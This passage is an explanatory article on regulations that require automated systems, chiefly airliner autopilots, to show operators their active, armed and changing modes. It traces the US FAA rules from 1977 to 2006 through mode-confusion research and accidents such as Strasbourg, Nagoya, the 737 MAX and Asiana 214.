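# Rules requiring automated systems to show operators their active operating mode

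## What an operating mode is, and what a rule can require to be shown

An operating mode is a state of an automated system that determines what the system controls, what target it pursues and how it responds to inputs. An airliner's autopilot has one mode for holding an altitude and others for climbing. A car may steer itself in one mode and leave the steering to the driver in another. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer for its user, may have several permission modes, which determine what it can do without asking. The same input can produce different results in different modes, or no result at all, so the operator needs to know which mode is active. Regulators of aircraft, trains, cars and other machines have written rules requiring systems to show this. Some of these rules are only a few general words long, while others specify details down to the shape of a symbol.

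The caps lock key switches a computer keyboard between two modes. Pressing the A key types "a" when caps lock is off and "A" when it is on. The active mode is the one currently governing the system's behaviour. Many keyboards have a small light that comes on with caps lock. This light is a mode annunciation, which is an indication, by text, symbol, light or sound, of which mode is active. Someone typing a password into a field that displays only dots has no other clue to the active mode, and may well enter the password wrongly several times before looking at the light.

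Researchers have never fully agreed on what counts as a mode. Degani, Kirlik and Shafto (1995), in *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, define it as "the system's manner of behavior". On their account, a machine can be in only one of a set of modes at a time, but a complex machine has several subsystems, each with its own set. Its full status is therefore a list of the active mode in each subsystem. An autopilot, for instance, has separate modes for thrust, direction and height. Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, still found publications that left "mode" and "mode confusion" undefined, and others that defined them only informally.

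An autopilot can change modes by itself, unlike caps lock, which changes only when somebody presses it. A pilot who wants to climb to 10,000 feet and stay there needs a climbing mode now and a levelling-off mode later. During the climb, the levelling-off mode is armed, meaning that it will become active automatically when a condition is met, in this case when the aircraft approaches 10,000 feet. A reversion is a change the system makes without a command to do so, usually to a simpler mode, for instance after losing a signal it depends on. Airliners show their modes on the flight mode annunciator, a strip on the pilot's main display that names the active and armed modes of the autopilot, the thrust control and the flight director (which draws guidance for the pilot to follow by hand).

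### How operators lose track

Mode awareness is the operator's knowledge of which mode is active and what it will do. Mode confusion is a false belief about either. Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, distinguish this from mode error, the wrong action that may result. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, point out that a mode error requires both an operator who has lost track of the mode and a machine in which the same action has different effects in different modes. A regulator who wants fewer mode errors can therefore target the machine's design as well as the operator's awareness.

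The simplest way to lose track of a system's mode is to select the wrong one. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, describe a universal remote control with buttons for the television, stereo, video recorder and cable box. A viewer presses the video button, starts a film, and presses "mute" when the phone rings. Nothing happens, because muting is a television command and the remote is still in video mode. Subtler mode errors have occurred in cockpits. Sarter and Woods describe an autopilot mode called Open Descent, in which the engines go to idle and altitude limits programmed earlier no longer apply. A pilot could enter it by pulling the altitude knob after selecting a lower altitude, by pulling the speed knob in one particular mode, or just by selecting a lower altitude while the aircraft was levelling off at the old one. The last of these is easy to miss because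 selecting an altitude feels like only changing a number. An unnoticed mode change of this kind contributed to a crash at Bangalore in 1990.

Sometimes the system changes mode by itself. Andre and Degani report an incident from Degani's driving. He set his car's cruise control at 40 miles an hour in slow traffic on a rainy night, then pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles. By his exit he had forgotten about the cruise control, and nothing in the car showed that it was engaged. He lifted his foot to coast. At just under 40 the cruise control resumed, and he lost control of the car as it sped into an intersection, which was empty.

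An operator can also know a mode's name without knowing how it behaves. Degani, Heymann and colleagues (2000), in *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction*, mapped the height modes of an airliner's autopilot in a simulator and found that its "Vertical Speed" mode behaved in two ways, so a pilot could read the mode's name correctly and still not know whether the aircraft would stop climbing. Normally the aircraft climbed at the chosen rate and levelled off at the altitude set on the dial. But if the pilot turned the dial to an altitude the aircraft had already passed, the climb continued with no upper limit. Once the aircraft had started levelling off, this happened only if the new altitude was below the one at which levelling-off had begun. For example, if the aircraft began levelling off at 9,000 feet on the way to 10,000 and is now at 9,500, dialling 9,200 gives the autopilot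 a new target to capture, but dialling 8,800 sends the aircraft into an unlimited climb.

*Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg et al., 2025), a study by the Dutch research organisation TNO, adds another cause of confusion for car drivers. They may misjudge what the system's workings mean for safety, for example by looking away from the road without realising the system cannot handle a complex merge.

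### What a display can supply

Much of the later literature credits Andrew Monk, who published a study of mode errors in 1986, with separating two kinds of mode awareness: knowing which modes exist and what they do, and knowing which one is active now. Van der Ploeg and colleagues call these Type 1 and Type 2 and credit both to Monk, while Plum and Shi trace the numbered labels to a 2020 paper by Kurpiers and colleagues. The distinction matters for regulation because an annunciation shows the operator which mode is active, but knowledge of what the modes do has to come mostly from training, manuals and experience.

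What a machine should show depends on the task and on what its users already know. Degani and colleagues illustrate this with a toy machine. When the user presses a button, the machine passes through state 2 if a certain condition is true or state 3 if it is false, and ends in state 5 either way. A user who only wants to reach state 5 doesn't need to see the condition, but one who must go through state 3 needs to see it before pressing the button. Displaying the condition correctly doesn't help a user who has never heard of it, because that user doesn't know what it affects.

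Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied airline pilots through the 1990s, gave the best-known account of what happens when both kinds of knowledge are insufficient. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) defines an automation surprise as a situation in which the crew is surprised by something the automatic flight system has done or failed to do. It starts when the crew is wrong about what the system is set up to do, and the error can go unnoticed for some time. Crews generally discover it from the aircraft's behaviour, for example when it flies through the altitude where it should have levelled off, and seldom from the displays. By then there may be little time to recover. The risk is greatest when the system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the crew's understanding of it is incomplete, and feedback about what it is doing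 is weak.

Bredereke and Lankenau illustrate the delay with a diagram of a machine that has four modes and a user's mental model of it that has only three. Given the same inputs, the machine and the mental model diverge at the second input, but their outputs match until the fourth. For two steps, the user is wrong about the mode and cannot tell from the machine's behaviour. An annunciation is useful in exactly that interval, provided that someone looks at it and understands it.

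Besides better displays, Sarter and Woods proposed fewer and simpler modes, and training in how to use them under pressure. The computer scientist John Rushby, whom Bredereke and Lankenau quote, went further and blamed most reported surprises on automation so badly designed that no plausible mental model could represent it. If Rushby is right, a rule that covers only displays leaves the main cause in place. It may still be worth having, since designers add modes for commercial reasons that such a rule does not affect.

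### Why a switch is poor evidence

The position of a switch or button shows which mode the operator requested, which may not be the active mode. The system may have rejected the request because some condition was not met, or accepted it and since changed to another mode. If a push-button springs back after being pressed, its position does not show which mode was requested either.

In Degani's car, the controls looked the same whether the cruise control was only switched on or was engaged at a stored speed while the driver overrode it with the accelerator. Andre and Degani conclude that even a driver who fully and accurately understood the system could not have told from the controls what lifting off the accelerator would do. A target value shown in a window can mislead in the same way. Some pilots whom Sarter and Woods studied entered a new flight-path target without activating a mode to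 pursue it, and were surprised when the aircraft did not respond. Under the current US rule for airliner autopilots, the position of a selector switch does not count as an indication of the mode.

### Six questions to ask of a rule

Rules on mode annunciation differ mainly in how they answer six questions.

1. *Which states count as modes?* A rule may cover only "on" and "off", or every active mode, or armed modes as well. An "on" lamp would have satisfied the narrowest kind of rule in Degani's car and would not have told him that the cruise control was about to resume. The two behaviours of "Vertical Speed" pose the same problem at a finer grain, since a rule that requires the mode's name to appear does not reach differences hidden under one name.

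2. *Must the indication be continuous?* A message that appears for a few seconds and vanishes leaves the operator to remember it. A sustained indication is there to consult before acting, though the operator can still fail to look. Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton (1992), in *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback*, tested this with 24 people using a text editor in which the same keys either typed letters or moved the cursor. A second task on another computer kept interrupting them. Turning the whole screen dark pink in typing mode reduced mode errors. Having people hold down a foot pedal to stay in typing mode reduced them more: by the broader of two ways of counting errors, the pedal accounted for 15.6 per cent of the variation and the pink screen for 4.8 per cent. After an interruption the pedal also got people back to work faster, while the screen colour made no significant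 difference. Text editing is a long way from flying, but the result is a warning against assuming that whatever is on a screen is also in the operator's mind.

3. *Must it report the system's actual state?* A lamp wired to a switch has all the weaknesses of the switch. A strict rule requires the indication to come from the part of the system that is doing the controlling, so that a refused request or a reversion changes what the operator sees.

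4. *Must the system signal the changes it makes itself?* Pilots do not stare at the annunciator; as Sarter and Woods explain, they look at it when they expect a change. A new word on the display can therefore go unseen precisely when nobody asked for the change. They suggest sound or touch as ways of drawing attention, because the operator's eyes are often busy. Monk's experiment, as Sellen and colleagues report it, cut mode errors by a third with a sound that accompanied each keystroke and depended on the mode. Alerts have a price, however. If every routine transition sets off a chime, the operator has one more thing to interpret at the busiest moments.

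5. *How distinct must modes look?* Sarter and Woods describe a cockpit window in which pilots entered either a rate of descent or an angle of descent, depending on the mode. Spoken aloud, "two thousand five hundred feet" a minute and "two-point-five degrees" are hard to mix up. In the window they looked almost the same. Words can be as slippery as numbers: Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues (2021), in *Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation*, reviewed 103 papers and found text to be the most common way of indicating a mode, with no common vocabulary for it. "Assist", "auto", "autopilot" and "supervised" all appeared.

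6. *Who tests whether operators understand?* The manufacturer may do it, or the regulator, or nobody. The test is harder than it sounds. Plum and Shi know of no established standard method for measuring mode awareness in driving, and they show why behaviour alone is a weak guide. Take a driver who texts while using driver assistance, automation that steers and controls speed while the driver must keep supervising (Level 2 on the scale of the engineering body SAE International). That driver may believe the car is in automated driving, in which the system performs the whole driving task within set conditions and the driver need not supervise (Level 3 and above). Or the driver may know perfectly well which mode is active and text anyway. Only the first is mode confusion. Questionnaires, reaction times and eye-tracking each have gaps of their own, and van der Ploeg and colleagues recommend combining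 methods. Their study arose because the Dutch infrastructure ministry was considering whether to add such human-factors checks to type approval, the official clearance of a vehicle model before sale.

### Prescriptive and performance rules

A regulator can answer these questions with a prescriptive rule or a performance rule. A prescriptive rule specifies the means, such as which symbol to use and its position and colour. A performance rule specifies the result, in words such as "unambiguous" or "minimize confusion", and leaves the means to the manufacturer. The US autopilot rule combines the two, because it imposes a general duty to minimize confusion and also excludes switch position as a way of indicating the mode.

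An inspector can check compliance with a prescriptive rule by looking at the display. Such a rule also standardizes vocabulary across machines, so operators who move to another manufacturer's product do not have to learn new names for the same modes. But it covers only the modes its drafters foresaw, and operators may misunderstand the required symbol even when the machine displays it correctly. A performance rule can cover modes invented after it was written, and it directly addresses whether operators understand the display. But someone has to decide whether a display is unambiguous enough, and without an agreed measure of mode awareness, that decision rests largely on judgement.

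Degani and colleagues offer a way to make part of that judgement exactly. Given formal descriptions of the machine, the task and the user's understanding, an analyst can check whether the display provides enough information to do the task without ambiguity. An analyst using this method would have found the problem with the cruise control, where identical controls concealed two different responses to lifting the foot. The user's understanding is the difficult part to describe because, as Bredereke and Lankenau note, extracting a mental model from a real person is laborious and unreliable, and the model changes as the person learns and forgets. They think even an imperfect model is worth checking, because a confusion found in a model drawn from the training material may recur among the people who trained on it.

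## Airliner autopilots: the US rule from 1977 to 2006 and the crashes behind it

Since 1977, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs, has barred designers of new airliners from relying on the position of a switch to show pilots which mode a flight director is in. It extended the ban to autopilots in 1978 and built a much fuller rule around it in 2006. By then, two crashes had shown that a flight could go badly wrong even while the cockpit correctly displayed the active mode. The rules are in Part 25 of the US aviation regulations, which sets design standards for transport category airplanes, the class that includes jet airliners.

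### A sentence about switches

The earliest version, the FAA's *Flight director systems* (1977), is two sentences long. It requires a way to show the crew the flight director's current mode and specifies that "[s]elector switch position is not acceptable as a means of indication."

The FAA had originally proposed that the indication be "independent of the mode selector switch". According to the notice announcing the final rule, the FAA's *Airworthiness Review Program Amendment No. 5* (1977), one commenter complained that this phrase would dictate design. Another pointed out that modern panels had lamps built into the selector buttons, which showed the mode clearly but were not independent of the switch. The FAA agreed with both and replaced the phrase with the sentence about switch position. The rule therefore allows a lighted selector button to indicate the mode, but not a knob that only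 points at a label.

A commenter also objected to the parallel rule for small aeroplanes, arguing that on some flight directors the position of the switch was indication enough. The FAA replied that it knew of no flight director on which the switch reliably showed the current mode, and that experience in service had shown that the switch position and the actual mode could differ. It did not name an accident. In response to concerns about cost, it said the rule applied only to aircraft types whose makers applied for a certificate after it took effect, so nobody had to refit an existing aircraft. Such a rule reaches the airline fleet slowly, as new types replace old ones.

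The FAA was still reviewing the matching proposals for autopilots, and adopted them a year later in its *Airworthiness Review Program Amendment No. 7* (1978). The resulting paragraph, in the FAA's *Automatic pilot system* (1978), repeated the sentence about switch position word for word. It applied only if the autopilot "can be coupled to airborne navigation equipment", so it did not cover autopilots that could only hold a heading or an altitude. Neither version mentioned armed modes or required any indication of a mode change beyond the new mode's name replacing the old one.

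### Reading a flight mode annunciator

The flight mode annunciator runs along the top of each pilot's main display. On the Airbus A320 it has five columns. The first three name the modes for thrust, height and direction. The fourth shows what kind of automatic approach the equipment can currently support, and the fifth shows which autopilot, flight director and autothrust (automatic engine control) are engaged. Active modes are in green on the top line, with armed modes in blue underneath. Other displays differ in detail. For example, armed modes are white on the generic display reproduced in *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008), an article in the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine.

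An instrument landing system uses transmitters beside the runway to send out two radio beams. The localizer marks the runway's centreline, and the glide slope marks the path of descent. In this example, an aircraft starts its approach in level flight, on a heading given by a controller. The first three columns then change as follows.

| What happens | Thrust | Height | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
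| Level flight on the controller's heading | SPEED | ALT | HDG |
| Pilot presses the approach button | SPEED | ALT, with G/S armed | HDG, with LOC armed |
| Aircraft reaches the localizer beam | SPEED | ALT, with G/S armed | LOC* |
| Aircraft settles on the centreline | SPEED | ALT, with G/S armed | LOC |
| Aircraft reaches the glide slope | SPEED | G/S* | LOC |
| Aircraft settles on the descent path | SPEED | G/S | LOC |

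SPEED means the autothrust is adjusting engine power to hold a target speed. ALT holds an altitude and HDG holds a heading. The asterisk marks the brief capture phase, when the aircraft is turning or pitching onto a beam. After the pilot presses one button, the system makes the next four changes by itself, and a white box appears around each new mode for a few seconds. If the system had rejected the pilot's request, the only sign on the annunciator would have been the missing blue words, and the aircraft would have flown straight through the beam.

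This is a simple case. Boeing researchers whom Rosenkrans cites counted about 25 thrust, lateral and vertical modes on a typical airliner.

### Strasbourg, 1992

On the evening of 20 January 1992, the crew of Air Inter flight 148, an A320, were flying an approach into Strasbourg that had no glide slope, so they had to set the descent themselves. On the A320, the pilot could choose an angle in degrees in flight path angle mode or a rate in feet per minute in vertical speed mode. A single button switched between the two modes, and both used the same knob and display window. A descent angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as −3.3, and a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as −33.

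The approach required a 3.3-degree descent, or about 800 feet a minute at the aircraft's speed. The aircraft instead descended at about 3,300 feet a minute and hit a wooded ridge near Mont Sainte-Odile, killing 87 of the 96 people on board.

The cockpit did show the active mode. The annunciator displayed "V/S" for vertical speed and "FPA" for flight path angle, the window had matching labels, and the flight director's guidance symbols changed shape with the mode. A display like this satisfies the 1978 wording, which required only an indication of the current mode.

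The crew most likely believed they had commanded a gentle descent at 3.3 degrees. Rosenkrans describes an FAA-funded website on cockpit automation that quotes the accident report as attributing the descent to an unintentional command by a crew who thought a different vertical mode was selected. The French commission of inquiry, however, said in its formal conclusions that it could not establish the reason with certainty. It thought it fairly probable that the crew had confused the modes or dialled in the wrong value, and very unlikely that the panel had failed.

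The commission found that the layout of the vertical mode control could have contributed to the crash, since it made certain errors more likely under a heavy workload. It concluded that the displays for monitoring the descent were adequate in normal use but gave too little warning to a crew who had already misunderstood the situation. It also criticized the pilots for making few cross-checks and saying little to each other, and noted that the aircraft had no ground proximity warning system. Airbus later changed the window to show vertical speed in four digits, so that it no longer resembled a flight path angle, but did not change the modes or the annunciator.

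### Nagoya, 1994

On 26 April 1994 the first officer of China Airlines flight 140, an Airbus A300-600, was flying an approach to Nagoya by hand. At about 1,000 feet he accidentally triggered a lever on the throttles that selects go-around mode, which is used to abandon a landing and climb away. Engine power rose and the aircraft levelled off above the glide slope.

The annunciator showed go-around mode, and the captain noticed. He told the first officer that he had triggered the lever, and later that he was still in go-around mode. But the crew did not leave the mode, and they engaged the autopilot while still trying to land. The first officer pushed the control column forward to descend. In response, the autopilot, still in go-around mode, moved the horizontal stabilizer, the large adjustable surface at the tail, nearly to its nose-up limit. On this aircraft, pushing the column did not disconnect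 the autopilot in that mode. When the captain took over and power increased again, the nose rose to more than 50 degrees and the aircraft stalled. Of the 271 people on board, 264 died.

This crew knew the mode's name but did not understand what the autopilot would do in that mode if a pilot pushed against it. Japan's accident investigators concluded that neither pilot sufficiently understood the mode change or how to override the autopilot, and that unclear descriptions in the manufacturer's manual had contributed. They criticized the cockpit's indications for lacking a direct warning that the stabilizer was moving far out of position, not for any fault in the annunciator. They also criticized the design of the lever. Airbus had already offered a modification that would let a firm push disconnect the autopilot, but had not made it mandatory, and the airline had not yet installed it.

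A better annunciator would have helped much more at Strasbourg than at Nagoya, though the two accidents are often cited together as cases of mode confusion. At Nagoya the pilots needed training in what the mode did, an alarm about the stabilizer, or an autopilot that yielded to their control inputs.

### The 1996 report and the 2006 rule

After Nagoya the FAA set up a Human Factors Team to study how crews worked with automation on airliners from Boeing, Airbus, McDonnell Douglas and Fokker. Its report, *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems*, appeared in June 1996. The team named awareness of modes and of the flight path among the main weaknesses in pilots' situational awareness, and reported hearing concern about modes for every aircraft it studied. It considered the problem common to several manufacturers and thought that the methods for designing aircraft, training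 crews and writing regulations all took too little account of human performance. The finding about modes is based on what manufacturers, airlines and pilots told the team and on a review of accidents and incidents, so it shows how widespread the concern was but not how often pilots lose track of modes.

The new rule took another ten years. In its 2004 proposal, which Rosenkrans quotes, the FAA explained that newer designs were more complex from the crew's point of view and that studies had shown insufficient awareness of "modes, transitions and reversions" to be a significant safety vulnerability. The final text, the FAA's *Flight guidance system*, took effect on 11 May 2006 and replaced the two earlier provisions with one section covering the autopilot, flight director and autothrust.

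| | 1977: 25.1335 | 1978: 25.1329(h) | 2006: 25.1329(i) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Flight directors | Autopilots that can be coupled to navigation equipment | Autopilot, flight director and autothrust |
| What the display must indicate | Current mode | Current mode | Current mode, including armed modes, transitions and reversions |
| Who must be able to see it | The flight crew | The flight crew | Each pilot, under all expected lighting conditions |
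| Is switch position enough? | No | No | No |

In the approach described above, a display without the blue words would have satisfied the 1978 wording. It would not satisfy the 2006 wording, because the pilots could not see that the localizer and glide slope modes were armed.

The new paragraph begins by requiring that functions, controls, indications and alerts be designed "to minimize flightcrew errors and confusion" about the system's behaviour. This duty is broader than the requirement to display modes. A certification engineer could use it to object to a window in which −3.3 and −33 look similar but mean very different things, even if the annunciator is correct. However, the rule sets no threshold for "minimize", so people can still argue about how much redesign is reasonable.

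In 1975 the FAA proposed that malfunction indicators be effective "under all cockpit lighting conditions". Commenters objected that this covered everything from lightning to total darkness after an electrical failure, and the FAA narrowed it to "probable" conditions in the final rule of 1977. The 2006 mode rule uses the word "expected", which avoids the same objection.

Neighbouring paragraphs of the rule require that each pilot get a warning when the autopilot disengages. The warning must be both visible and audible, and distinct from every other warning in the cockpit. When the autothrust disengages, each pilot must get a caution, which is a less urgent alert. A change from one active mode to another needs only an indication. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight guidance system* shows that the text has not changed since.

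### How the FAA advises manufacturers to comply

The FAA's Advisory Circular 25.1329-1C, *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2016), gives the details. An advisory circular describes one acceptable way to meet a rule, and manufacturers may propose another. The circular therefore uses "should" for its recommendations and "must" for what the regulation requires.

The circular recommends a positive indication of engagement that the crew can read without undue attention and without having to remember anything. It treats a flight director as engaged only when it is switched on and displaying guidance. Removing the guidance bars is not enough to show that a pilot has switched it off, because the bars also disappear for other reasons, such as invalid data. If the autothrust engages by itself to protect the aircraft from an unsafe speed, it should be clear that it has engaged and why.

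The mode display should show what the system is doing, what it will do next, and its target, such as a speed or an altitude. Active and armed modes should appear in different places and colours. The circular also recommends making it apparent when a mode the pilot selected has failed to engage or arm, which would give an A320 pilot on the approach described above more to go by than missing words.

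Under the FAA's circular, only "operationally relevant" mode changes need to be displayed. Altitude capture, the short phase in which the aircraft levels off, is relevant because a pilot's actions may have different effects during it. In some aircraft, merely selecting a new altitude during this phase could trigger Open Descent, as Sarter and Woods described. The step from capturing the localizer to tracking it need not be displayed, so the A320's asterisk goes further than the circular recommends.

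The circular recommends that when an armed mode becomes active, the display draw attention to it briefly, for instance with a box or flashing for ten seconds. Sound should be limited to special cases. An annunciation may be too unclear or too weak for a busy crew to notice, so manufacturers should consider what would happen if the crew missed a change, and add an alert if the consequences are serious enough. For example, the circular recommends a warning sound, a visual alert or both if the approach mode is lost while the autopilot stays engaged.

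Several passages in the circular address problems like those at Nagoya with recommendations that don't depend on pilots reading a mode's name. An autopilot should disengage when a pilot applies significant force to the controls, and the circular mentions 25 pounds as a suitable level on some aircraft. Below that level, the automatic trim should not work against the pilot in a way that would cause unacceptable motion if the autopilot then disengaged. Under the heading "bark before bite", the circular recommends alerting the crew when the autopilot has been holding an unusual control input for a long time, since the aircraft could pitch or roll abruptly when the autopilot disengages.

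The circular also addresses the unlimited climb that Degani and colleagues found in "Vertical Speed" mode. As an example of conflicting commands, the FAA describes almost the same case, in which a pilot sets a climb and then selects an altitude below the aircraft. It advises that the display should make clear what the system will do. A manufacturer who follows this advice has to show a difference in behaviour that the mode name alone does not reveal. The regulation itself does not clearly require this.

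### Do pilots notice?

Boeing researchers cited by Rosenkrans reported in 2004 that pilots missed 30 to 40 per cent of mode changes on the annunciator, even though a green box appeared briefly around each one. The circular recommends just such a box, but this finding suggests that highlighting helps only some of the time and that designers should not rely on it for important changes. The figure may overstate the problem, because pilots who expect a change may not look for it, and an undetected change can be harmless.

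A 1995 simulator experiment, also described in Rosenkrans, is closer to the dangerous case. Researchers caused vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded, and the annunciator displayed every one normally. Eleven of the twelve pilots deviated significantly from the intended flight path. The group was small, and the researchers had set out to provoke trouble, but a wrong or missing display is unlikely to explain the result. Later studies used eye-tracking to see where pilots were looking, and the next section discusses them along with the crash of Asiana flight 214.

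Reports that pilots filed with a NASA safety database show how mode changes go unnoticed on ordinary flights. In 2007 the crew of a Boeing 737-700 were turning to an assigned heading when they hit another aircraft's wake. The flight director changed from following the selected heading to a mode called control wheel steering. Neither pilot noticed until a controller corrected them, when they were about 70 degrees off course. In another case, the first officer of a DC-9 knocked the autopilot out of altitude hold while cleaning its panel with a wet wipe. The aircraft climbed about 300 feet before the crew stopped it. Such reports cannot show how often mode changes go unnoticed, because pilots choose whether to file them. Most of this evidence also comes from aircraft designed before 2006, so it is more useful for judging the annunciator as a device than for judging the current rule.

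Airlines have tried to use procedures to make up for mode changes that pilots miss. The US airlines' trade association recommended that pilots scan the annunciator deliberately, instead of looking only to confirm a selection they have just made, and the Flight Safety Foundation recommended calling out every mode change. A callout can make both pilots aware of a change only if one of them has noticed it.

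Others have focused on the modes themselves. A team from NASA and the avionics maker Rockwell Collins mathematically analyzed a simplified model of a regional jet's flight guidance system and found hidden modes, pilot inputs that had no effect, and surprising ways of entering and leaving unusual modes. Boeing presented a design with only seven modes for the whole flight, whose indications describe what the aircraft is doing, such as "CLIMB" or "LEFT TURN". Rosenkrans reports that the aim was to free pilots from memorizing rules for each mode. This approach is close to John Rushby's view that the automation causes most of the surprises. The 2006 rule's requirement to minimize confusion could support such a redesign, but the rule does not limit the number of modes.

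### Europe, a broader rule and helicopters

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed matching changes in *Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) and adopted them the following year in CS-25, its certification specifications for large aeroplanes. The mode paragraph, CS 25.1329(i), has the same number and substance as the American one. Because the two regulators harmonized their texts, a manufacturer can design one annunciator for both markets. The legal form differs slightly, because EASA's specifications become binding on a manufacturer when the agency certifies a particular design against them.

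A broader rule, 25.1302, took effect in Europe in 2007 and in the United States in 2013. It covers all equipment that pilots use from their seats and does not mention modes. Manufacturers must give the crew the information they need for their tasks in a clear and unambiguous form. Equipment behaviour that matters to the operation must be predictable and unambiguous, and the crew must be able to intervene. As far as practicable, the design must also help trained pilots catch or survive errors that a manufacturer could reasonably expect, such as selecting the wrong mode.

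Helicopters have had less attention. For large helicopters, the Federal Aviation Regulations' *Flight director systems* used the same two sentences as the 1977 airliner rule. The current text, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Automatic pilot and flight guidance system*, contains the sentence about switch position twice, once for the system in general and once for autopilots coupled to navigation equipment. The FAA amended this section in 2023, but it still requires an indication only of the current mode, not of the armed modes, transitions and reversions that the FAA added to the airliner rule in 2006.

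### The six questions applied to 25.1329(i)

1. *Which states count as modes?* Active and armed modes of the autopilot, flight director and autothrust all count, and the display must cover transitions and reversions too. The circular lets designers leave out submodes that make no operational difference.

2. *Must the indication be continuous?* The rule does not use the word. Since it requires an indication of the "current" mode, a message that vanished while the mode was still active would be hard to defend. The ten-second highlight is an addition to the lasting indication.

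3. *Must it report the system's actual state?* Yes, in effect. The display has to indicate the current mode, and the position of a switch does not count. The rule does not specify which component the signal must come from.

4. *Must the system signal the changes it makes itself?* It must indicate them, but no sound is mandatory unless the autopilot disengages. Flashing, boxes and extra alerts are recommendations.

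5. *How distinct must modes look?* The controls and indications must be logical and consistent. No regulation fixes the vocabulary, so a pilot who moves from one manufacturer's aircraft to another's has to learn new names for similar modes.

6. *Who tests whether operators understand?* The manufacturer demonstrates compliance to the FAA by analysis, simulation and flight tests. The circular recommends evaluating whether the displays make crews aware of what the system is doing, and sets no pass mark for understanding.

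### The 737 MAX and the edge of the rule

All six answers apply only to a flight guidance system. The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moved the stabilizer to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. It worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. Faulty sensor readings activated it repeatedly on Lion Air 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines 302 in March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people. The cockpit had no annunciation that MCAS was active. The pilots could see and hear the trim wheels turning, but on a 737 these also turn for other reasons.

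MCAS probably fell outside the mode rule. The FAA's circular defines flight guidance as the work of autopilots, flight directors and automatic thrust. It treats equipment that stays mechanically connected to the primary flight controls when the guidance system is off as part of the flight controls, which are covered by other rules. The stabilizer's trim mechanism fits that description, and MCAS acted only with the autopilot off. The US rule on systems that augment an aircraft's stability, 25.672, requires a warning of any failure that could be unsafe if the pilot were unaware of it, but not an indication that the system is operating.

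An FAA engineer could still have cited the circular in asking for an MCAS annunciation. The circular also covers interactions with "stability augmentation and trim functions". A note on aircraft that are out of trim counts certain speed trim systems among the functions of flight guidance, and recommends mode and status annunciations for them "where appropriate". Boeing had developed MCAS as an extension of the 737's speed trim system. But the circular is guidance, and Boeing could easily have replied that an annunciation was not appropriate for MCAS.

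A rule with wider scope would have helped only a limited amount, because a light reading "MCAS" would have meant little to a crew who had never heard of it. Boeing had left MCAS out of the manuals and training it gave to airline pilots, and Indonesian investigators listed this among the factors in the Lion Air crash. Before the aircraft returned to service in the United States in late 2020, the FAA required changes mainly to MCAS itself, which now compares two sensors and acts only once each time they show the nose too high. Pilots also receive training on MCAS, and the existing warning light for a failed speed trim system now covers a failure of MCAS too.

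## Asiana flight 214: a mode that was displayed and not understood

On 6 July 2013 Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 arriving from Seoul, struck the seawall in front of runway 28L at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died. The aircraft was flying about 30 knots below its target speed. The autothrottle, the 777's automatic engine control, had gone into a mode called HOLD 77 seconds before the impact, and in HOLD it does not control speed. The pilot flying believed it was maintaining the target speed. Both pilots' main displays showed the word HOLD for all but about the last five of those 77 seconds.

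The Nagoya crew knew the name of their mode but misjudged what it did, while the Asiana crew made both mistakes, missing the name and misjudging the mode's behavior. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, interviewed the crew and many of their colleagues, so the record covers what the pilots believed as well as what the display showed.

### The approach

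The pilot flying had 9,684 hours of experience but was new to the 777. *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) reports that he had been a captain on the Airbus A320 and had logged 33.5 hours in the 777 under instructors. The instructor beside him knew the aircraft well but was supervising a trainee for the first time. A relief first officer watched from the seat behind them.

The runway's glide slope was out of service, so the crew had to descend without its guidance. They let the aircraft drift high, and five nautical miles from the runway it was about 400 feet above the proper path and still fast. Test pilots from Boeing and the FAA later tried the approach from that point in a simulator and could not stabilize it by an altitude of 500 feet without exceeding Asiana's limits on descent rate.

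Until then, the autopilot had been in vertical speed mode, controlling the rate of descent, and the autothrottle had been in speed mode (SPD), controlling airspeed through engine thrust. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected flight level change (FLCH SPD). In this mode, the autopilot controls airspeed by raising or lowering the nose, and the autothrottle supplies the power needed to reach the altitude set on the panel. The pilot had just set that altitude to 3,000 feet, the height to climb to if they abandoned the landing. The aircraft was at about 1,550 feet, so the nose rose and the thrust levers moved forward to begin a climb.

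He disconnected the autopilot, pulled the levers back to idle and pushed the nose down. Pulling the levers against the autothrottle put it into HOLD, which cuts power to the motors that move the levers, so they stay where the pilot leaves them. In a normal FLCH descent, the autothrottle also goes into HOLD once the levers reach idle, but this is harmless because the autopilot maintains the speed by raising or lowering the nose. With the autopilot off, no automatic system was controlling the speed.

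Albright, in *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214*, reproduces the NTSB's timed sequence, from which these entries come.

| Local time | What happened | Autothrottle mode | Airspeed (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:26:26 | Pilot flying selects FLCH SPD | THR (thrust) | 172 |
| 11:26:29 | He disconnects the autopilot | THR | 169 |
| 11:26:33 | Levers reach idle | HOLD | 165–169 |
| 11:26:38 | Target speed on the panel changes to 137 | HOLD | 165 |
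| 11:27:15 | Aircraft passes 500 feet | HOLD | 137 |
| 11:27:31 | Aircraft is at 219 feet, well below the glide path | HOLD | 122 |
| 11:27:39 | Caution chime sounds at 124 feet | HOLD | 114 |
| 11:27:47 | Engines are speeding up after the instructor pushes the levers forward | THR | 103 |
| 11:27:50 | Aircraft hits the seawall | THR | 106 |

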